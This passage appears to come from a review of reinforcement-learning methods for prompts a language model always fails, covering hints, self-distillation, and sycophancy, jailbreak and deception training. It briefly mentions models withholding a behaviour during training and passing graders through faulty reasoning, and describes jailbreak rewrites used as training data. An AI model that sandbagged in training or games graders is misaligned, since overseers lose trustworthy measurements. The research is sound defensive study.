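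In practice, both methods depart from the exact correction by applying the ratio to each token separately. Suppose a hinted answer has 500 tokens, ten of them with a ratio of 0.1 and the rest with a ratio of 1. The ratio for the complete answer is their product, 10^−10, so an exact correction would effectively discard it. When the ratios are applied separately, 490 tokens keep their full weight and the other ten keep a tenth of theirs. The model can therefore learn from the answer, but it learns least from the steps that depended on the hint, much as LUFFY without policy shaping learns least from unlikely tokens.

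Results are mixed on whether the correction is worthwhile. When Zhang and colleagues tried it in Scaf-GRPO, the average fell from 50.9% to 47.3%, still above GRPO's 45.2%. They attribute the drop to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits the effect of ratios outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, because far more tokens fell outside the range. This explanation is incomplete, because for a right answer, clipping cancels the update only when the ratio is too high. Removing a hint should usually produce a low ratio, which weakens the update but doesn't cancel it. Nath and colleagues found that clipping made training diverge after about 50 steps, so they removed it, while Agrawal and colleagues kept it and had stable runs.

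Guide-GRPO gives hints only when every unhinted answer has failed. The model then writes a second set of answers with the hint, and the trainer scores both sets as one group. This raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 49.3% to 51.0%. With a longer answer limit, it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average from 52.9% to 56.3%, but the smaller model's by only 0.3 points. Nath and colleagues also show that hints help the model solve problems it had failed in every unhinted attempt, but that test leaves the hints in place. Their benchmark averages don't show how many such problems the trained model could solve without hints.

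### What remained once the prefixes were removed

Agrawal and colleagues tested this with hints that were prefixes of a reference solution, covering the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of it. On hard problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, the success rate (the expected reward) rose from 9.1% with no prefix to 79.0% with the full solution. The 79.0% partly measures copying, because the prompt with the full solution asks the model to rephrase it in its own words.

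They then collected 595 MATH problems that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed 64 times in a row. For each problem, they tried five prefixes, chose the shortest one that gave at least one success in eight attempts, and trained on the problem both with and without it. They also made their own versions of POPE and of PrefixRL, which puts the prefix at the start of the model's answer instead of in the prompt. They repeated the process for two smaller models, using problems that those models had failed. The table gives success rates on the training problems when attempted without a prefix.

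| Training method | 7B model | 3B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| GRPO | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| PrefixRL | 4.0% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| POPE | 6.8% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Off-Context GRPO | 6.2% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Training with prefixes clearly helped where GRPO achieved almost nothing, but the model lost most of the ability when the prefix was removed. After Off-Context GRPO, the seven-billion-parameter model solved 14.8% of the 595 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 13.2% after POPE, 7.0% after GRPO and 4.7% before training. It still failed about 500 of the problems in all 16 attempts. Subtracting 14.8% from 79.0% doesn't measure the loss, because the 79.0% comes from an experiment that evidently used an easier set, on which the model started at 9.1%.

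On other mathematics benchmarks, Off-Context GRPO had the best average success rate at all three model sizes. For the largest model it scored 31.7%, against 30.3% for POPE and 27.8% for GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the correction matters more for smaller models, because PrefixRL and another uncorrected method did worse than GRPO at those sizes. But on the problems the models had always failed, the uncorrected POPE had the highest success rate at every size, by a large margin for the three-billion-parameter model. One would expect this, because the correction reduces the credit for successes the model could hardly have achieved alone. The smaller models had only one run each, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

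### How much help is too much

A short hint leaves more of the reasoning to the model and keeps the hinted and unhinted probabilities closer together. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if each of the hint's n tokens changes the log-probability of an answer token by at most η, the correction for that token lies between e^(−nη) and e^(nη). With η at 0.01, the correction is at most a factor of 2.7 for a 100-token hint and 148 for a 500-token hint. The bound covers one answer token at a time, so the correction for a complete answer can still be extreme.

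Zhang and colleagues found that giving more help than necessary lowered scores. Going straight to the concrete calculation steps reduced Scaf-GRPO's average from 50.9% to 48.4%, and revealing all four parts of a hint at once reduced it to 47.7%. But leaving out the calculation steps also reduced it, to 48.0%, presumably because the vaguer hints were not enough for some problems. These differences are small, since a single AIME problem changes the average by about half a point.

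Timing also seems to matter. When Scaf-GRPO offered hints from the first step, its average was 46.2%, only one point above GRPO's. When it waited until 10% to 40% of the way through training, its average was 49.5% to 50.9%. About 60% of the gap between offering hints immediately and waiting until 15% of the way through comes from six problems on AIME 2024, so the benefit of waiting is less certain than the averages suggest.

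The evidence against giving hints for problems the model can already solve is stronger. Nath and colleagues compared three rules for when to add hints. Giving them only after every answer had failed produced an average of 51.0%, and giving them whenever fewer than a quarter of the answers were right produced 50.5%. Giving hints on every problem apparently taught the model very little about solving problems without them. That rule produced an average of 41.0%, barely above the untrained model's 38.4% and far below ordinary GRPO's 49.3%.

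Trainers don't seem to need to keep adjusting the hint as the model improves. Agrawal and colleagues tested a version that first tries each problem without a prefix at every step, and lengthens the prefix only while all the answers fail. It raised unaided success on the 595 problems to just 2.5%, compared with 6.2% when they chose each prefix once before training. However, the fixed version trained on twice as many prompts, because its data included every problem both with and without a prefix. POPE also keeps its prefixes fixed.

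### The model as its own teacher

A hint can also help the trainer evaluate an answer the model has already written. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use hints this way in Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model first answers normally. It is then given extra information, such as an error message from running its code, and recalculates the probability of every token in its original answer. The update then works as in on-policy distillation, except that the model with the extra information takes the place of a stronger teacher. In one example, the model wrote a short program that listed the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was to leave out n. The recalculated probabilities differed from the originals at only a few tokens, so the update could target the mistake and leave the rest of the program alone.

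SDPO can learn from eight wrong answers if the feedback explains what went wrong. If the feedback only marks answers right or wrong, SDPO gives the teacher a successful answer from the same group as extra information. When all eight answers are wrong, no such answer exists, so the teacher has no more information about the solution than the student.

With error messages and failed tests as feedback, SDPO raised an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's overall score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues also tested questions the model almost never solves. On these, the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of succeeding once in 64 attempts, or a success rate below about 0.05% per attempt. They trained a copy of the model on one question at a time while it was still looking for a solution, and it needed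 a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of finding one.

This is impressive because the model had no hint in its prompt and no solution to learn from. The result shows that feedback on failures can lead to a first success, at least when the feedback is as informative as a failed test. It doesn't show whether training on many such questions would produce a lasting ability, since each copy of the model specialised in a single question.

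On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a related method from 2026, shows the teacher the correct answer, while the student sees only the problem. Agrawal and colleagues point out that neither OPSD nor SDPO specifically targets uniform failure, where the teacher has to score answers that are mostly wrong. Like other on-policy distillation methods, both also have little effect on tokens the student almost never chooses.

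Having the solution also doesn't always make the model a good teacher. Yang and colleagues' small student still failed most of its hardest problems when shown the full solutions. The larger model in Agrawal and colleagues' prefix test got 79.0% right with the full solution, though on different problems. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, which also suggests that self-teaching depends on how well a model can use the extra information.

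### Where the hints come from

Writing a useful hint for a mathematics problem usually requires knowing how to solve it, whereas a hint towards honest or safe behaviour might be a plain instruction. POPE and Off-Context GRPO take their prefixes directly from written solutions. Scaf-GRPO uses DeepSeek-R1 to turn a known solution into hints, and Guide-GRPO uses GPT-4o for the same purpose. These models don't need to solve the problem themselves, but the quality of their hints still matters. With hints from a weaker model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Scaf-GRPO's average score was 49.0%, about two thirds of the way from GRPO's score to the score with DeepSeek-R1's hints.

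If only the final answer is known, a stronger model can try to work out the solution. In *Beacon*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that answers questions about images and can run code to crop, enhance or measure them. When all eight of the model's answers to a question failed, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to solve it. If Gemini succeeded, it turned its solution into a list of steps and subgoals without the final answer. The model being trained then wrote eight more answers with this hint, and the update used the same corrected ratio as Guide-GRPO.

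Adding these hints to GRPO raised the average on 13 benchmarks from 57.1% to 57.6%. When Wang and colleagues also used a reward that discouraged unnecessary tool use, the hints raised the average from 57.8% to 59.0%. The gains are modest, and the benchmarks include many questions the model could already answer. The method also can't produce a hint for a problem the stronger model can't solve, which is a serious limit for developers of the strongest models.

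Hints that don't draw on a known solution seem much weaker. Agrawal and colleagues tested written advice in place of solution prefixes on the problems that the seven-billion-parameter model had always failed. Fixed hints raised unaided success to 2.7%, compared with 0.7% for GRPO, though most kinds of fixed hint could draw on the reference solution. A version based on self-correction also reached 0.7%, and one with hints from a frontier model reached 0.8%. Sensible advice can apparently still leave out the step the model is missing. The main exception is SDPO's first successes on programming questions, where the information came from running the code.

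## Whether zero successes means the model cannot succeed

Sampling more answers is usually enough when a model gets a prompt right once in 50 attempts, but a model that succeeds once in a billion attempts needs hints or demonstrations. A trainer who has seen only eight wrong answers can't tell these cases apart. To choose between the remedies, the trainer has to know which success rates a run of failures rules out.

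### What a run of failures rules out

The usual 95% upper bound on the success rate p is the value at which the chance of n independent failures, (1−p)^n, is exactly 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Solving (1−p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failures in a row | Exact upper bound on p | 3/n |
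|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 128 | 2.31% | 2.34% |
| 512 | 0.583% | 0.586% |
| 8,192 | 0.0366% | 0.0366% |

Eight failures are compatible with a model that succeeds nearly a third of the time.

The bound also assumes a single prompt chosen in advance, whereas trainers usually pick out the failures from a large set. If a model had a 20% chance of solving each of 1,000 prompts on any attempt, it would still fail about 168 of them eight times in a row. Those 168 prompts would seem impossible for the model even though they are no harder than the rest.

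The probability of a good answer is rarely exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that every answer keeps some chance of appearing unless the sampling setting discards unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Such a cut-off can make a rare good answer impossible, even if the same model would occasionally produce it in training without the cut-off.

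So what matters in practice is usually whether p is large enough for a given budget to find.

### How often a second look changes the label

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how reliable such labels are. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1,023 prompts from MATH, using GRPO with groups of eight answers, in five runs with different random seeds. They also sampled 128 answers to every prompt from one fixed checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. For 292 of the prompts, at most 10% of the checkpoint's answers were correct. Of these prompts, 218 had earned no reward in training, but the checkpoint solved 116 of those 218 at least once in 128 attempts.

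The 218 prompts with "no reward in training" include every prompt that earned nothing in at least one of the five runs. The paper's other counts imply that only 64 earned nothing in all five. The checkpoint also seems to have been a trained model, so some of its successes may reflect what it had learned from other prompts. Still, a developer normally has only one run, and would have given up on many of these prompts too early.

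The model failed all 128 attempts on each of the other 102 prompts, which puts the upper bound on its success rate for each at about 2.3%. These failures don't prove that it can't succeed, because it also failed all 128 attempts on nine further prompts that had previously earned a reward in all five runs.

Chakma and colleagues then asked how much the lists of hard prompts from two separate rounds of sampling would overlap. They divided the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. A prompt counts as hard if at most 10% of its answers are right. With eight answers, that means none are right, so the first row of the table covers only prompts with no right answers in a round.

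| Answers per prompt | Predicted agreement | Of 100 prompts on one list, number also on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 77 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 84 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 90 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 93 |
| 242 | 0.90 | 95 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | 97 |

These predictions come from a statistical model fitted to the 128-answer rounds, so the last two rows are projections. Chakma and colleagues recorded the statistical model's predictions for 40 and 64 answers before collecting new data. The predictions were close, with measured agreement about 0.03 higher in both cases. The numbers would differ for another language model or dataset because they depend on how many prompts lie close to the 10% line.

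Different training runs also disagreed about which prompts were hard, but most of this came from sampling. With 32 answers per prompt, resampling one checkpoint reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between separately trained models.

It is also better for a trainer to keep a running count of successes than to judge a prompt separately on each block of samples. A single estimate from 128 answers gave an agreement of 0.88. Splitting the same answers into four blocks, and labeling a prompt hard only if it was judged hard on all four, gave 0.79.

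Unreliable labels may harm training less than expected. Two versions of the hard set removed 5% and 28% of the usable training signal, but the resulting models differed by less than one point of accuracy. However, the experiment was too small to detect a difference that small, and average accuracy wouldn't show how the models performed on the removed prompts.

### Prompts that improve little despite occasional successes

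The lack of a first success may not be the whole problem. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, the study that Chakma and colleagues re-examined, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found many prompts that models failed to learn even after giving a right answer. They trained three small models on mathematics problems and tracked the problems with a starting success rate below 10%. They called a prompt unlearnable if the model gave at least one right answer during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end.

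| Model | No right answer in training | Learnable | Unlearnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.5% | 25.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 31.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2% | 14.2% | 16.7% |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because the researchers counted a prompt as learnable or unlearnable only if three separate runs agreed.)

A shortage of right answers doesn't seem to explain the difference. Chen, He and Zhao built every group from one right answer and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier right answers where necessary, and the difference remained. Training on the unlearnable prompts alone with groups of 64 did not help. Neither did supervised fine-tuning on right answers from a larger model. That result counts against the case for demonstrations, although the trained model was very small and had only 200 demonstrations for such prompts.

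Perhaps the model reached many of its correct answers through faulty reasoning. A judge model rated the reasoning behind correct answers much lower on unlearnable prompts than on learnable ones. In one example, the model found the correct volume of a solid by inventing a square with corners outside the permitted region and multiplying its area by an unrelated fraction. Training the model to give that answer more often teaches it nothing it can use on other problems.

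*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes similar cases, including a geometry problem where the model earned its reward by stating the answer with no reasoning. When the researchers trained models on one hard problem at a time, some improved on other problems and some got much worse. The same would hold for a rare "safe" answer that passed the grader by accident.

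Chen, He and Zhao suggest a deeper cause, that the model represents these problems badly. Their main evidence is that the gradients from right answers to unlearnable prompts point in different directions from those for other prompts. Chakma and colleagues found that the gradients for unlearnable prompts were also much noisier, because each was averaged over fewer right answers (a median of eight, compared with 65 for easy prompts). In the original comparison, gradients from easy prompts were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those from unlearnable prompts. When Chakma and colleagues used 11 right answers for every prompt, the ratio fell to 1.5. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable prompts had that many right answers, so the corrected ratio describes the easier ones.

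"Unlearnable" was also too strong a word. In Chakma and colleagues' runs, the average reward on these prompts rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, a little over a third of the rate for learnable prompts. They allowed much shorter answers than the original study, which may have changed the rates. But slow learning appears in both studies, and nobody has explained it convincingly. GRPO can't learn from a prompt until the model first succeeds on it, and for some prompts one success is apparently far from enough.

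### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes answers it could already produce more likely. If the second view is right, a model whose true success rate on a prompt is zero will keep failing that prompt however long the training runs.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine points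 at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the untrained model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

A model given many attempts might guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning by hand. Of 25 GSM8K questions that the untrained model got right less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one right answer with sound reasoning. The same was true of five of six clear cases on AIME. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. Their description of these training runs seems right.

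But pass@k can fall even when a model gains some problems, if it loses more. Wu and colleagues counted both gains and losses, with at least 1,024 attempts per question in the comparisons below. They mainly tested ProRL, a version of GRPO that trains for much longer than usual and periodically resets the reference model. Its developers hold that prolonged training extends what a model can solve.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Solved only after | Solved only before | Never solved |
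|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Prolonged training made some questions newly solvable, mostly outside mathematics, but it lost more than three for each one it gained. Luck can't explain that imbalance, because two identical models would gain and lose about equally often. Luck could explain some of the 48 gains, since a question that a model solves once in 2,000 attempts may appear in one count and not the other. Where training helped most, it usually made rare successes common. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised the success rate from 12% to 96%, but the models before and after training both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts.

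Supervised fine-tuning did better on this measure. Starting from the same model and dataset, it gained 28 Minerva questions and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat the untrained model at every number of attempts.

The studies published in 2026 have narrowed the disagreement but not settled it. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), ordinary GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the untrained model could solve and newly solved 5.4%, so gains and losses nearly cancelled out. *What Broke & Why* describes a 14-billion-parameter model that gained 2.1 points when given one attempt but lost 3.4 when given 64. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which prompts share a limited set of solution strategies to explain why improving single attempts should reduce coverage elsewhere.

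On the other side, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions with tools. On one type of question, training raised the number solved at least once in 64 attempts from 77 to 81, with five gained and one lost. This is encouraging, but the gain is small and could be chance, since six coin tosses would give at least five heads 11% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering problems by difficulty can take a model past the limits of its starting model.

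Some of the evidence is less relevant to uniform failure than it looks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The model was counted as failing them before training because the test used only one answer, built from the most likely token at each step. With a single random sample, the model before training already solved them 23.5% of the time, and it could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

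*Select and Improve* (2026) has a cleaner design, in which models were fine-tuned on examples of forward reasoning, backward reasoning or both before reinforcement learning. Models that had seen only one strategy improved on the problems suited to it and made essentially no progress on the rest, while those that had seen both improved on all the problems. Reinforcement learning evidently improved the models' use of strategies they had already seen but did not lead them to discover the missing one.

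Still, reinforcement learning does seem able to add ability in some cases. The graph-search model went from no successes to solving about 85% of the hard puzzles after easier ones were added to the training data. Another model went from complete failure to near mastery of a new kind of programming puzzle when it was given partial credit. Neither model had an expert solution to copy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, takes the reasonable middle position that new behaviour can emerge when a task is near the edge of what the model can do. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) similarly treats the losses as a redistribution of success between prompts, not as a fixed limit on ability.

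The critics have shown that a model given ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards learns to solve few new problems and loses the ability to solve some others. These comparisons are weak evidence about the biggest training runs, because the largest model in them has 32 billion parameters.

### What theory proves about coverage

Theorists call the missing condition coverage, which means that the starting model gives good answers a reasonable probability. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with the coefficient

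C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all prompts x and answers y

where π_ref is the starting model and π* is the best model under the training objective. If the best model would always give a certain answer and the starting model gives it 0.1% of the time, C is at least 1,000. Roughly speaking, C is the number of answers a trainer must draw before a good one turns up. A large C means poor coverage.

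They prove two results for a simplified language model in which training adjusts only a final linear layer. The first is that good coverage is not necessary for learning from few graded answers. An algorithm that deliberately looks for informative answers can manage with a number of grades that does not grow with C. The second is that coverage is necessary for learning with little computing. Any algorithm that works by sampling from the model may need at least about

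min(C, e^(R/β))

samples, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The second term appears because a strong penalty keeps even the best permitted model close to the starting one. Clever exploration can therefore save a great deal of grading, but it can't avoid generating the answers. Tuyls and colleagues' novelty measure had the same limit when it picked answers from an existing pool.

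*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies the kind of update that GRPO uses, again in a linear model. If the model starts with probability α of answering a prompt correctly, the number of graded answers needed grows in proportion to 1/α. If the model is no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

Guessing the combination of a 20-digit lock can take up to 10^20 tries if a grader checks only the complete combination, but at most 200, or ten per digit, if it checks each digit as it is entered. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that step-by-step rewards reduce the number of tries similarly, provided that the model gives each correct next token a reasonable probability. This requires a grader that can recognise a correct step, which VinePPO lacked on the graph puzzle.

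Experiments agree with the theory in simple cases. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for producing a specific quotation. A model already fine-tuned to be more likely to produce it learned to do so. The unmodified model and one made less likely to produce the quotation did not learn at all.

However, a model's coverage can change during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that best-of-many sampling always takes its answers from the starting model, whereas reinforcement learning takes them from a model that keeps changing. Whether learning continues depends on the changing model's coverage. That coverage can get worse, as it did when Song and colleagues' models tried fewer distinct answers to unsolved questions. *BroRL* (2025) found in simulations that drawing many more answers per prompt kept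 correct answers from losing probability.

Training on other prompts can also improve coverage, as it did on the graph puzzle. The theorems therefore justify giving up on plain sampling when p is tiny, but not concluding that the model could never learn the behaviour.

### Tests that would separate the causes of a zero

Zero successes can result from too few samples, an ability the model rarely uses on that prompt, a missing ability, or a faulty task or grader. A simple intervention should have a different effect in each case.

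| Test | Result | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grade an answer known to be right | The grader rejects it | Faulty grader or reference answer |
| Sample more from the same checkpoint | A few sound successes appear | Too few samples |
| Reword the prompt or add worked examples of other problems | The success rate jumps | Ability present but rarely used |
| Train briefly on a few related examples, then test on new prompts | Still no successes | Ability probably missing |

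It makes sense to check the grader first, because this takes little effort and a faulty grader would spoil the other tests. A trainer might then draw eight answers for every prompt and, where all eight fail, up to 120 more, stopping once someone has confirmed a success. Reading the successes matters as much as counting them, since a lucky guess is weak evidence of ability.

When a good answer is available, the trainer can measure its probability without sampling. For a short answer, this gives a lower bound on p, because other good wordings can only add to it. Any one wording of a long solution has a tiny probability, so researchers use perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability per token. Wu and colleagues scored solutions that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for AIME 2024 problems. The untrained model's perplexity was 1.70 on problems that it could solve but ProRL could not, and 8.76 on problems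 that neither could solve. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.59 and 0.11 per token. There were only a handful of such problems, and high perplexity can also reflect an unfamiliar style.

Changing the prompt is the most direct test for an unused ability, but the added text must not contain the answer, because the model could copy it. The training test should use only a handful of examples, because enough of them could teach the ability from scratch. Prompts on which the model already succeeds can show how much a handful normally changes. A model might also withhold a behaviour during training that it can produce, so failing all these tests would not prove that the ability is missing.

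## Whether the findings from mathematics hold for alignment behaviour

A model that always gives way to a pushy user can often answer the same question honestly when asked plainly. When it can, a trainer may be able to get an example of the missing behaviour from the model itself, without a human expert, a stronger model or thousands of samples. This seldom works for hard mathematics problems, because plainer wording doesn't give the model the idea it lacks.

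Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. They then recorded the model's internal activations on the same questions without the suggestion, and copied those activations in while the model read the questions with the suggestion. The model now avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, with no change to its parameters. So it mostly had what it needed to resist the suggestion, although it had already resisted about half the time, which is far from always failing.

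### Taking the answer from an easier prompt

Context distillation turns this into a training method. The trainer adds an instruction that makes good behaviour likely, such as a request to be honest, and samples an answer. The model then learns to give that answer when the instruction is absent. Consistency training is closely related. It takes the model's answer to a plain prompt and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains something misleading, such as the user's opinion or a jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's refusals). Both methods can use the ordinary supervised loss,

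−log π(y | x_hard), with y sampled from π(· | x_easy)

where x_hard is the prompt the model fails and x_easy is the plain or instructed version.

Let p be the success rate on the hard prompt and q the rate on the easy one. If p is 0.001 and q is 0.9, GRPO needs about 1,000 answers to get one success, while ten answers to the easy prompt give about nine good training examples. The supervised update also stays large when the good answer is very unlikely, as it does with expert demonstrations. But without a filter, this training moves p towards q whatever q is, so the result depends on how well the model behaves on the easy prompt.

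An instruction of this sort is a hint, and hints in mathematics lost most of their benefit once the trainer removed them. There is some reason to expect better results with alignment behaviour, because a hint for a hard mathematics problem has to be specific to that problem, whereas one sentence can serve for every harmful request and produces much the same behaviour each time.

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a sentence telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, a separate safety classifier removed unsafe results, and the model trained on the rest without the instruction. For harmless prompts, the model wrote its training answers with no instruction, which was meant to preserve its helpfulness.

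Lee and colleagues measured safety error as the average of four rates. Three are the shares of harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, which are sets of harmful requests, and the fourth is the share of refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can look harmful. The average fell from 19.6% to 4.5% for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only from 50.2% to 42.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which still gave harmful answers to 74% of the StrongREJECT requests. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a model has some safety knowledge from earlier training, and the smaller model may have had little.

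They also built the data without the instruction. The model answered each prompt five times, and they kept the prompt only if all five answers were safe. After training on this data, the Qwen3 model's error was 21.3%, slightly worse than before training. A prompt with a 50% chance of a safe answer passes this filter 3% of the time, and a prompt the model always fails never passes. This is good evidence that filtering a model's ordinary answers can remove the prompts that matter most for safety. But the rule is unusually strict, and keeping any safe answer would have retained many more prompts.

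### How far the model has to move

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer the model's own answers. Let α be the probability that the model's ordinary answer to a prompt passes the safety classifier. For any distribution r over passing answers, they prove that

KL(r ‖ π_ref) = −log α + KL(r ‖ π_ref⁺)

where π_ref⁺ is the original model's distribution restricted to passing answers. Any method that makes the model always pass has to pay the first term. It grows slowly, from 6.9 when α is one in a thousand to 13.8 when α is one in a million. The second term is zero only if r matches the model's own safe answers, so those answers require the smallest change.

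Ordinary sampling rarely produces safe answers when α is small. The instruction makes them common, but it also changes which ones are most likely. If it makes one safe answer 100 times more likely and another, equally likely at first, 300 times more likely, the second term is only about 0.13. An outside model's answers could make that term much larger. This doesn't cover a model for which α is exactly zero, and a small change in probabilities doesn't by itself guarantee better behaviour.

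For the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), GRPO reduced the safety error from 48.2% to 37.0% in 21.3 hours. Lee and colleagues' method reduced it to 29.7% in about three hours. They also tried on-policy self-distillation, in which the model writes answers without the instruction and the same model, given the instruction, scores every token. This reduced the error to 28.9% but took 37.2 hours. Self-distillation might have worked less well if the model had almost never begun a safe answer, but before training this model gave harmful answers to only 53% to 68% of the requests in each harmful set.

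### Training on observed failures

To build training data against jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues wrote several jailbreak versions of each harmful request and kept a version only if the model complied with it but refused the plain request. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. They then trained the model to answer each jailbreak with the refusal it had given to the plain request. On ClearHarm, a test with both familiar and new jailbreaks, the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

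This selection is also why the method worked safely. Irpan and colleagues note that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe, and they avoided this by removing from the training data any requests the model didn't refuse when asked plainly. The model fails on those requests with and without the jailbreak.

A researcher who took part in the Anthropic study of automated alignment research proposed a similar rule for deception, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe. It was the best human idea for that failure. The method starts with facts that Gemma 2 2B reliably states when asked neutrally. It then pressures the model to contradict each fact, for instance by offering a reward or building a falsehood into the request, and samples two or three answers. Prompts on which the model gives in get priority for training. The training target is an answer to the task without the pressure,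 written under a short honesty instruction that is left out during training. The model's false answers help choose the prompts, but the model is not trained on them.

The table compares this rule with two others. The second column is for keeping any prompt with at least one failure in three samples. The third is for keeping prompts with mixed results in three samples, as a variance filter would, and the last is for Lee and colleagues' filter without the instruction.

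| Success rate on the prompt | Kept for a failure | Kept for mixed results | Kept for five successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 27% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 27% | 59% |

Only the first rule keeps the prompts a model always fails. It can use them because the good answer comes from a different prompt. Nobody has tested this rule by itself. The best method from the study's AI agents closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, more than the human proposal did. That method also trained on the model's own honest answers, but it did not concentrate on observed failures. The human researcher described the rule as a way to save training time, with no guarantee of larger gains.

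### What the automated researchers used

The agents proposed 1,601 methods for ten alignment failures, and 74% used the target model's own answers. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The 74% result shows that small models can improve on many failures without a teacher, although the study excluded benchmarks on which the model scored near zero. It doesn't show that a model's own answers are the best data, because the rules barred the agents from using a larger model's answers or writing answers themselves.

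One example in the study adapts DPO in a way that would suit prompts the model always fails. The model answers a question, a fixed reply challenges the answer, and the model then responds under two contrasting instructions. DPO uses the response that keeps the original answer as the preferred one and the response that gives way as the rejected one, so it has a useful pair even if the model always gives way by default.

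A model's own answers weren't enough in every setting. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reran the search for sycophancy methods with restrictions on what the agents could use. The score combines three benchmarks so that a weak result on any one keeps the overall score low.

| Permitted methods | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data, including the model's own answers | 4.5% |
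| The same, plus matching a frozen copy's token probabilities | 18.7% |
| No restriction on the method | 26.4% |

The best unrestricted method also trained the model to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy whose internal activations had been pushed away from sycophancy. This suggests that the training objective can matter as much as the source of the answers. However, each row comes from a single search on one two-billion-parameter model, and plain fine-tuning closed 37% of the gap on the feedback benchmark. Its combined score was low mainly because it closed only about 1% of the gap on another benchmark. Irpan and colleagues had better results with plain fine-tuning, but their test used factual multiple-choice questions, where ignoring the user's suggestion is a simpler skill.

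### Safe reference answers inside GRPO

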